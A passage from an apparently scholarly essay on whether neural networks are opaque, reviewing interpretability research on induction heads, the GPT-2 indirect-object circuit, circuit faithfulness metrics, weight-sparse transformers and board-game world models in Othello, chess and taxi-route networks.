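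If Yin and Steinhardt are right, the mechanism that researchers understand better seems to matter less for the ability they most wanted to explain. That weakens the optimist's case as well as the hypothesis about induction heads. Researchers can say step by step how an induction head finds the token it copies. A function-vector head is defined by what it contributes, and that definition doesn't explain how the head identifies the task of naming capitals from "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo".

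### Training a model to copy less

Induction heads might still be necessary for few-shot learning earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt found that in seven Pythia models, induction heads emerged around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but none changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

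Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested a related idea by changing the training. They trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same text. For one, they ignored the loss on any token that completed a pair already seen in the text, so copying could do little to reduce the training loss. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens. The model developed fewer and weaker induction heads, and its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. A control model that ignored the same number of tokens at random learned to repeat almost as well as the ordinary one, so training on fewer tokens cannot explain the difference.

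The altered model could still learn from a few examples. On 34 tasks that require more than copying, it averaged 19.5% accuracy, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. Some prompts, however, happened to include the right answer among the examples. When Şahin and colleagues removed these cases, the altered model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. On three tasks that involve whole sentences, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 39.2% to 4.7%, so most of its apparent success on them had come from reusing answers in the prompt.

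The altered model still formed function-vector heads and showed no abrupt phase change. This is good evidence that few-shot learning does not need the sudden, strong development of induction heads that Olsson and colleagues observed. It does not rule out a smaller contribution from induction heads, since the altered model could still copy to some extent. The main comparison used one training run per condition, although a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

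### What carried over

Premise 3 can mean that the component exists in large models, that it does the same job there, or that it explains the same share of their general abilities, and each of these claims requires different evidence.

The most widely supported claim is that induction heads exist. Besides the models that Olsson and colleagues trained, Tom Lieberum found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, as he reported in another comment on their paper. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found them in all eight small open models it examined, with top scores between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 expected for a random head. Researchers usually calculate such scores from attention alone. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), for example, shows a model the same 1,000 common tokens twice and averages the attention that each token in the second copy gives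 to the token that followed it in the first.

A high score shows only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a different method for finding that place. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and records its *position*, and the induction head then attends to the next position. The score does not distinguish the two methods. To claim that the mechanism carried over to a large model, researchers would have to trace the connection between the heads there too. Elhage and colleagues reported that large models form many induction heads, which are built on previous-token heads, but they could not fully explain those models.

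There is also causal evidence that the heads do the same job in larger models, at least up to a few billion parameters. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all the induction heads from three models predicting artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while removing the same number of other heads made little difference. A model with 3 billion parameters became much worse but stayed above chance, so it must have had some other way to use the context. The heads also do not work alone. In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the top induction head damaged copying, but removing the MLP in the same layer did similar or greater damage.

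The direct evidence that induction heads account for much of models' general in-context learning ability is strong only for small attention-only models, and only by Olsson and colleagues' measure. In models with more than a billion parameters, the best-controlled ablations are evidence against this claim for few-shot tasks. None of these experiments was done on a frontier system.

Olsson and colleagues had asked why, if the mechanism of in-context learning changes between small and large models, none of their measurements showed the change. Yin and Steinhardt's results suggest that those measurements mainly tracked the use of repeated text, for which induction heads remain important, and were a poor guide to few-shot learning, where other heads matter more. An optimist who wants to extend an explanation from a small model to a large one therefore has to test it on the large model and on the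 ability it is supposed to explain.

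## Circuits for single tasks in ordinary language models

Researchers can avoid extrapolating from a toy model by explaining one thing that a model trained on ordinary text does. Success would show that the mechanism behind that one behavior is not essentially opaque. Wang, Variengien and colleagues made the best-known attempt in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads in each, which is tiny by current standards.

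### How GPT-2 small picks a name

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small favours "Mary" over "John". Mary is the indirect object of the sentence, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 such sentences from 15 templates, and the model preferred the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of them. Their main measure was the logit difference, the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. It averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a test case, puts the model's accuracy at only 79.7%. The scoring may differ, since a third word can beat both names.)

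A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim 26 heads in seven groups carry out this rule. They found the heads by working backwards from the logits with path patching, looking at each stage for heads that influenced the ones they had already found. The table covers the 23 heads they list in their main discussion.

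| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Record at "went" that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 2 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and note its position |
| Induction | 2 | Attend from the second "John" to "went" and supply the same position |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry this information to the final "to" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
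| Name mover | 3 | Attend from the final "to" to "Mary" and copy the name |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues tested many of these roles separately. For example, to check that the name movers copy names, they calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The induction heads, which copy the next word in toy models, unexpectedly turned out to mainly supply a pointer to an earlier position in this task.

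The account leaves out the MLP layers, which kept running in all the experiments. The model still performed well when any one MLP layer other than the first was removed, but it could not do the task when all the later ones were removed together. The circuit therefore explains how attention heads route information about the names, but the MLP layers' contribution remained unexplained.

### Testing the circuit

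One of the three tests Wang and colleagues set is faithfulness, which requires a circuit to do the task about as well as the whole model. This is a weaker requirement than describing the mechanism the model actually uses. They replaced the output of everything outside the circuit's heads, except the MLP layers, with the average output over sentences that contain three unrelated names. This average preserves the information that a name should come next but removes the information about which name occurs twice. The circuit alone had a logit difference of 3.10, 87% of the model's.

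A circuit can pass this test and still omit parts that the model uses. When the team removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. They therefore also tested for completeness by removing the same set of heads *K* from the circuit *C* and from the whole model *M*, and comparing the average logit differences *F*:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

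If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, this gap should be small for every *K*. It was small when *K* was a random set or a whole group of heads. But when the team picked heads one at a time to widen the gap, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The sets that produced such gaps usually mixed heads from several groups, and the team could not say what these sets had in common.

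The circuit passed the third test, minimality, which requires every head in it to affect the result. For each head, the team found a set of other heads such that, with those already removed, removing that head too changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads fell short of the full model by only 0.1 on the faithfulness test, compared with 0.46 for the circuit that included them. But the simpler circuit did much worse on completeness when the team removed random sets of heads or whole groups of them. A researcher who relied on faithfulness alone would have preferred the less complete explanation.

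The circuit helped predict a mistake by the model. If the model detects a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the drink, and the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from less than 1%. An extra mention of John had no such effect. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what the heads do with the altered text.

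This is a partial success by the standard that the modular addition network met. Wang and colleagues described a procedure and predicted an error, but the circuit is a poor basis for predicting what happens when certain combinations of heads are missing.

### How the score depends on the method

The figure of 87% also depends on how one measures it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used exactly the same method of ablation. They then measured the indirect-object circuit again in several ways:

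| Change to the method | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Cut connections between components instead of replacing whole components | Higher |
| Insert activations from another sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ignore the token positions at which the circuit's heads are supposed to act | Lower |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average the percentages | Higher |

Some combinations scored above 100% and others below zero. Miller and colleagues think the version that cuts connections at specific positions best represents the original hypothesis, and its median score was well over 100%.

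The order of averaging and dividing affects the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%. Dividing separately for each sentence gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. When the model's logit difference on a sentence is close to zero, the percentage can be very large, which is presumably why a few sentences scored in the tens of thousands. Even among the middle half of the sentences, scores could differ by as much as 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

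Some of the sensitivity to method is harmless. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that reports what fraction of the characters so far are *x*. One of the transformer's connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every text. Replacing that signal with the one from another text changes nothing, but replacing it with zeros breaks the program. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit therefore depends on whether tracking positions counts as part of the task. Similarly, replacing signals with averages, as Wang and colleagues did, isolates how GPT-2 chooses between two names, while replacing them with zeros would also test how it predicts that a name comes next.

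Researchers can deal with this by stating which question they are asking. The differences between sentences are a greater problem for premise 2, because the question is the same for every sentence.

### Directions that only seem to matter

A head can carry several kinds of information at once, so researchers often look for a single direction within its activations, or within those of an MLP layer. One method is to train a direction until patching along it changes the model's answer as intended. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the activations on two prompts and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the patch replaces $x_B$ with

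$$x_B + (v\cdot x_A - v\cdot x_B)\,v$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the model's answer even if the model does not use the direction. In a simple example, the activations have two coordinates, with $x_A = (1, 0)$ on one prompt and $x_B = (-1, 0)$ on the other. The first coordinate differs between the prompts but does not affect anything later in the network. The second could change the answer, but it is zero on both prompts. If $v$ points halfway between the two axes, the patch turns $x_B$ into $(0, 1)$. The second coordinate is now 1, a value it has on neither prompt, so the answer changes through a route that the model was not using.

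Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in GPT-2 small, in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the indirect-object circuit. The direction nevertheless seemed to encode the positions of the names. They expect such directions to be common in MLP layers between two communicating components. Using Wang and colleagues' circuit to decide where to look, they also found a direction in the residual stream that does seem to encode the positions, and confirmed it with further experiments.

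Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. These objections may well reduce the range of cases that should be called illusions, but they do not change the arithmetic of the two-coordinate example, in which a patch has the intended effect through a value that the network never takes on either prompt. A successful patch along a trained direction therefore needs support from another kind of evidence.

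### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

GPT-2 small has only 117 million parameters. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), at Google DeepMind, tried the same methods on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, but tried to explain only how it gets from the text of the right answer to its letter, not how it knows which answer is right. This step is harder for a language model than it sounds. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time on a standard benchmark, but a version with 7 billion parameters managed only 26%, about what guessing would give.

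Lieberum and colleagues found 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) that supplied 80% of the direct positive contributions to the right letter's score. Copying these components' activations from one question into another recovered most of the model's performance on the first question. Some were "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and copy it. They rely on earlier heads that bring information from the text of that answer to the end of the prompt. Other components followed no such general rule, including heads that attended mainly to one fixed letter, whatever the right answer was.

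The team then asked how a correct letter head recognises the right label. They compressed the information it uses into three dimensions without loss of performance, and in this space the labels A, B, C and D formed four clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron. They guessed that the dimensions encode an item's place in a list, so that B means "second item".

Changing the line breaks or removing the introduction to the question made no significant difference, as this explanation predicts. But when the team replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads must respond partly to an item's place in the list and partly to the particular letters. The team also tried the labels 1 to 4, but Chinchilla itself did badly with them, so that result is weak evidence for or against the explanation.

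If Lieberum and colleagues had tested only ordinary questions, they would have credited the heads with a more general mechanism than the heads actually have. Existing methods could locate important components in a model about 600 times the size of GPT-2 small. It was much harder to say exactly what information those components used, and the team call their results "relatively noisy and at times contradictory". For premise 3, this means that the ability to find a circuit carried over to the larger model better than the ability to describe it.

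### The same steps in different heads

Even a correct description of a circuit might apply only to one model at one point in its training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tested this in Pythia, a family of models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. They traced circuits for four simple tasks, including indirect object identification, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

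Individual heads changed function during training. In a model with 160 million parameters, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, but other heads took over and the model's performance stayed steady. To test whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the relevant effect at each step of the algorithm came from the heads that were supposed to carry out that step. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the final answer. They stayed stable through the rest of training and were also high in the larger models.

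The circuits differed in detail. The 160-million-parameter model's circuit had no duplicate-token heads, unlike those of the larger models. Heads that lower the score of a repeated name helped the Pythia models, whereas the similar negative heads in GPT-2 small worked against the right answer. Larger models tended to have larger circuits.

This is encouraging for premise 3, because a description of the steps stayed accurate through changes that would have made a list of heads out of date. But all the models had a similar design and the same training data. Tigges and colleagues tracked the algorithm itself on only one task and did not trace circuits in the two largest Pythia models. They think harder tasks, which allow more varied solutions, may give different results. Wang and colleagues had already seen a hint of this in GPT-2 medium, where some of the heads that directly affected the answer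 did not attend to the names.

### Training a network to be readable

These studies, all from 2022 to 2024, examined models without changing how they were trained, and treated whole attention heads as the parts. Anthropic's later attribution graphs use finer parts. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues changed the training itself. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small transformers on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with an ordinary dense network, in which almost every weight is nonzero, and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights allowed. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

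Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when everything else was replaced with average values. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing the circuit from a sparse model severely damaged its performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

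One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has only nine connections:

1. One neuron in an early MLP layer responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. Another neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text.
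4. The sign of that signal determines which mark the model predicts.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute the average, and the complete model did fail on long nested lists when they tested it. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could also cause it to make a mistake.

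These explanations are much more detailed than the one for GPT-2 small, and the quotation-mark circuit comes close to meeting premise 1 for a single mechanism. But the team interpreted only three circuits by hand and chose them for their apparent simplicity. The team had less success with the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. The circuits' components also have other uses. The quotation-mark circuit uses nine of its components' 41 connections to the rest of the network.

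*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain single weights without starting from a chosen task. It reports success for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, including one of Gao and colleagues' coding models, but not in dense models.

Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They do not expect anyone to build a frontier model this way.

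### From sparse models to dense ones

Like the modular addition network, networks built to be readable count against Duede's claim that nobody can know which algorithm a network develops in training. But their training method favoured simple circuits, so their simplicity is weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces such circuits.

Applying findings from sparse models to dense ones requires evidence that the two compute in similar ways, and Gao and colleagues offer some. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, as expected from the sparse circuit. The tokens that dense and sparse models predicted poorly were largely the same. Both results would be likely if the two kinds of model used the same algorithm, but different algorithms can also make the same mistakes.

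In a more direct test, the team trained a sparse model alongside "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model, and back again, at every layer. The training rewarded combinations of sparse and dense layers that still gave the dense model's predictions. The team then changed a readable signal in the sparse model, translated the change, and applied it to the dense model. When they switched the signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

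The team call these results preliminary. As with any steering experiment, they do not show that the dense model normally uses the corresponding signals, let alone the same circuit. Because the bridges were produced by training, a translated change might work through a route that is normally inactive, as in Makelov and colleagues' example. To rule that out, researchers would have to trace the signal through the dense model itself.

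Gao and colleagues suggest bridging a sparse model to a frontier model only on a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception, to save computing power. They accept that this may still fail, because more capable models may do complex tasks "in ways that fundamentally defy simple description". If so, a sparse model could match a frontier model's behaviour only with a circuit too large for anyone to read.

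## Knowing what a network represents without knowing its algorithm: board-game models

Researchers can sometimes find out what a network keeps track of without finding a short, readable circuit in it, as they have with networks trained on board games. They know what many of these networks' activations represent and can change them with predictable results, but they know only fragments of the procedure that produces the activations. Premise 1 requires them to know all the relevant elements, so these networks are a test of how far partial knowledge goes.

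### Reading and editing an Othello board

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a person given only a list of moves would have to replay the game to work out whose disc is on each square.

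Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and about 25 million weights, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was a single token, such as "C5", and the training data included neither the board nor the rules. After training, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal in 0.01% of positions, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. A version trained without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised games.

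The team then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. They did the same for a network trained on championship games between human players and for one with random weights. These are the error rates at the best layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
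| Random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Probes on the random network are wrong only 25.4% of the time, because even random weights preserve some information about which moves the players have made. Probes on the trained network are wrong 1.7% of the time, so the evidence for a learned board is the difference between 25.4% and 1.7%, which is still large.

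However, a nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the probe, rather than the model, computed the board. The result from the random network partly answers this, because a probe that could work out the board from a record of the moves should have done better on that network too.

Editing the board provides better evidence. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed that one chosen square had changed, repeated this at each later layer, and let the network finish its computation. They then compared the *N* legal moves on the edited board with the network's top *N* predictions and counted the moves it wrongly included or left out. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that could never arise in a legal game, the average was 0.06, compared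 with 2.59. The network cannot have learned the right answers for such boards from its training games.

Makelov and colleagues' warning about dormant routes also applies to these edits. But a dormant route would have to produce the correct legal moves for a thousand impossible boards, which seems unlikely to happen by accident.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the network represents the board linearly. Less than a year earlier, Li and colleagues had concluded that the same trained network's representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way", because linear probes had done so badly. Nanda and colleagues labelled squares by whether they belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than by whether they were black or white.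 With these labels, the accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%.

A square is black if it is "mine" and black is about to move, or if it is "yours" and white is about to move. This is the XOR function again, which no weighted sum can compute. A linear probe for colour therefore fails even if the network represents ownership perfectly and tracks whose turn it is. The nonlinear probes succeeded because they could convert "mine" and "yours" into black and white.

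The new labels also made editing much simpler. To change a square from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the residual stream at each layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, v_{\text{mine}}$$

This gave an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as Li and colleagues' more elaborate method. Adding the "empty" direction also erased a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors instead of 2.73.

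This is a good example of relative opacity. The weights stayed the same between 2022 and 2023, so the apparent complexity came from the labels researchers had used. The example also counts against a strong reading of what Humphreys called representational opacity, because the network learned its own representation of the board and people still found a translation. In hindsight the translation seems obvious, since the rules of Othello are the same for both players.

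This gives optimists limited support. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes could already read the board, so the discovery only simplified a known representation. As with modular addition, the researchers understood the task beforehand, and they could check every square against the true board. Nanda and colleagues took the episode as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network.

Later work has strengthened the claim that such networks represent the board. Much of an Othello board can be predicted without accounting for flips, so *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with a baseline that uses which player moved to each square, and when, but ignores flips. Only accuracy above this baseline is evidence that the network tracks flips. By this comparison, the claim holds most strongly for the "mine" and "yours" labels.

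For *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2, on Othello. When the researchers matched the models' features to the board without supervision, accuracy reached up to 99%, and different models had learned similar features. The board representation is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one small network, but these results do not explain how any of the models computes it.

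### How the network works out the board

Part of the computation is easy to explain. A square never becomes empty again once somebody has moved there, so to tell which squares are empty, the network only has to pass on which moves have occurred. Attention heads in the first layer do this. Nanda and colleagues found that a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before those heads and 98.9% just after them.

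Ownership is much harder to compute. A person would update the board after each move, but a transformer with eight layers cannot carry out up to 60 updates in sequence. It also cannot start from the finished board for the previous move, because it finishes each board only in its later layers, and earlier layers at the next position cannot read from those.

In the interim report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) proposed that the network uses many rules of thumb, each about a small part of the board. One such rule applies when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. The network then shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", because the player who moved to A4 is now the opponent. This rule ignores who owned B4 and C4 before the move, so it is sometimes wrong, and the network reaches the right answer only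 in later layers.

Lin and colleagues found similar rules for choosing legal moves. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, such as a particular diagonal line ending at a particular square. They looked for neurons that detect these patterns and scored each neuron using F1, an accuracy measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. For 75.2% of the patterns, they found a neuron in one of three later layers that scored above 0.99. With looser criteria, the figure was 90.6%. Some other neurons responded mainly to the move number, which is useful because corner squares, for instance, are rarely legal early in a game.

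Switching off one of the pattern neurons usually had little effect. In the middle layers, it lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5% and barely affected other moves. In the last layer, it raised the probability by 15%, so those neurons normally make legal moves less likely. Lin and colleagues suggest that this helps the network spread its probability evenly over all the legal moves, as its training on random games required.

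Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activation from at most four questions about the board. In the layer with index 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the team replaced the activations of well-fitted neurons with the trees' predictions, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed those neurons.

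The trees leave much unexplained. More than half the neurons in that layer did not fit a compact rule, and Singh and colleagues note that another researcher had found circuits for flipping discs that do not follow such rules. When they switched off all the neurons that their method linked to a pattern, the probability of the move that the pattern makes legal fell by an average of 0.062 outside the centre of the board, compared with 0.031 when a different pattern made the same move legal. It fell to less than 1% of its original value in only 7.7% of cases. Singh and colleagues infer that the network also finds legal moves in ways they missed.

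Nanda and colleagues had already seen signs of this. If the network worked out the board first and then the legal moves, the complete board should always appear in an earlier layer than the moves. But from about the middle of the game onwards, the correct legal moves often appeared first, even when the team required only the squares that matter for legality to be right. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed the predicted moves late in the game, with an average of 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without an edit. The network therefore seems to use the board alongside some shortcut that does not need all of it.

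Lin and colleagues' best guess is that the network's algorithm is just a collection of independent rules, although they cannot rule out that it has also learned a single compact algorithm. If they are right, there is no short procedure to find like the one for modular addition. This may be partly because Othello-GPT is very large for such a simple game, which gives it room to store many special cases. A smaller network might have to learn something more systematic.

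### Looking ahead in chess

Chess is a harder test because its positions are more complicated. Karvonen (2024) found in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* that a language model trained on chess games also represents the board. But the board alone does not determine which legal move a network will choose. A strong player might choose one by considering the opponent's replies or by recognising a familiar kind of position.

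In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied how Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, chooses its moves. They selected puzzles with a single best line of play that are hard to solve without looking ahead. Using activation patching, they found that activations at the squares where later moves in the line would land had an unusually large effect on the choice of first move. A simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela found a single best line.

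This is good evidence that Leela looks ahead in such positions, but Jenner and colleagues say they do not understand its exact algorithms well. They did not test whether Leela compares different lines of play, and they chose puzzles that favour look-ahead. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) reports that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines. How it looks ahead varies considerably with the position.

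Even a correct description of the look-ahead would not be enough to predict Leela's moves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on "forgotten" puzzles, in which Leela seems to find the solution partway through its computation and then drops it. A researcher who knew only that Leela looks ahead would expect it to solve these puzzles, but according to the paper, habits learned in training override the look-ahead.

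### Networks that pass the usual tests

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that a network can predict legal moves, and even pass a probe test, without having a coherent model of its world. They give the example of a game with seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, in which players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that picks a column at random, without any information about the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

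They therefore test longer continuations. If two sequences of moves $s_1$ and $s_2$ lead to the same state *q*, the network should accept the same set of continuations *L* after both:

$$q(s_1) = q(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; L(s_1) = L(s_2)$$

They call this the compression test. A companion test checks that the network accepts different continuations after sequences that lead to different states.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in their data. Each ride consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". Some networks learned from the shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest after random changes to the streets' lengths, and some from random walks. The last column shows how many routes remained valid when the researchers replaced 10% of the network's turns with random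 legal ones.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds current intersection | Compression score | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 8% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 3% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 100% |

Even the network trained on random walks scored only 0.50 on compression. The map that Vafa and colleagues drew from its routes contained impossible streets, such as one labelled northwest that ran east. They also drew a map from correct routes with errors added at the same rate as the network's, and this map was much closer to the real one.

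They tested Othello networks too. The one trained on random games did well on both tests and still played almost perfect games when the researchers forced it to make unexpected moves. The one trained on championship games failed. The objection therefore does not apply to the version of Othello-GPT that researchers have studied most closely. The results do show that legal moves alone are weak evidence that a network represents the board coherently, and that its training data can matter as much as its design.

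### Whether a network can reuse its board

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether networks apply what they have learned to new tasks. They gave every Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few examples, and examined its predictions for other games. If the network relies on the board, it should predict the same label for two games that lead to the same board, and often different labels for games that lead to different boards.

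A transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.703 out of 1 for treating identical boards alike, about the same as a transformer without that training (0.708). It scored worse than the other transformer at telling different boards apart (0.624 compared with 0.843), and it tended to confuse boards that have the same legal moves. When the researchers trained another type of network, Mamba, to output the whole board, its boards were often wrong but still had the right legal moves, because it had recovered just enough of the board for its original task of predicting moves.

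A transformer trained on planetary orbits predicted positions almost perfectly. But when Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict the force of gravity, its answers implied a different formula for each sample of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law.

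These experiments measure how a network learns a new task, which, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge, is a different question from what a finished network represents. Further training changes the weights, so a poor result does not show that the "mine" and "yours" directions were missing from the original network. But it is a good reason not to conclude that a network "understands" Othello just because a probe can decode the board from its activations, since a representation can support one task and be of little help with others.

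### A good map and a lost taxi

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, reply to the taxi study by looking inside the network trained on random walks. They calculated a direction in its activations for each intersection. At the best layer, they could read the taxi's position from these directions with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections they tested. They could also "teleport" the taxi by replacing the direction for its current intersection with the direction for an intersection next to the destination. In a sample of 200 cases, the network then took the correct turn from the new intersection 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they inserted random intersections.

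The evidence that the network represents the streets between intersections is good but less complete. When the team inserted an intersection and gave the network a turn, the correct next intersection gained the most activation for 76.6% of streets.

The network's map is good, but its routes make little sense. It stores thousands of intersections in a small part of its residual stream, so the directions that represent them overlap. Its training rides began about 9 moves from the destination, but half of the rides in the map test began at least 32 moves away. On a long ride that is still far from its destination, the signal for the true intersection weakens, and the signal for a wrong one can exceed it. The network may then choose a turn that exists only at the wrong intersection.

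Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by strengthening the signal for the true intersection. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, which is still far from perfect. They also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test, and the network placed both routes at the same intersection every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed. A low compression score is therefore poor evidence of an incoherent map in this network.

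Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) had also suspected that long routes confound the results. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, they chose test routes that needed no more planning than the training routes, so that poor planning would not be mistaken for an inaccurate map.

The reply's conclusion does not hold for the other two taxi networks, which were trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes. By Beckmann and colleagues' measure, only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections were readable in them. Vafa and colleagues seem to have been right about these two networks and wrong about the third, and researchers had to examine the activations to tell them apart.

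### Decoding a state and explaining a computation

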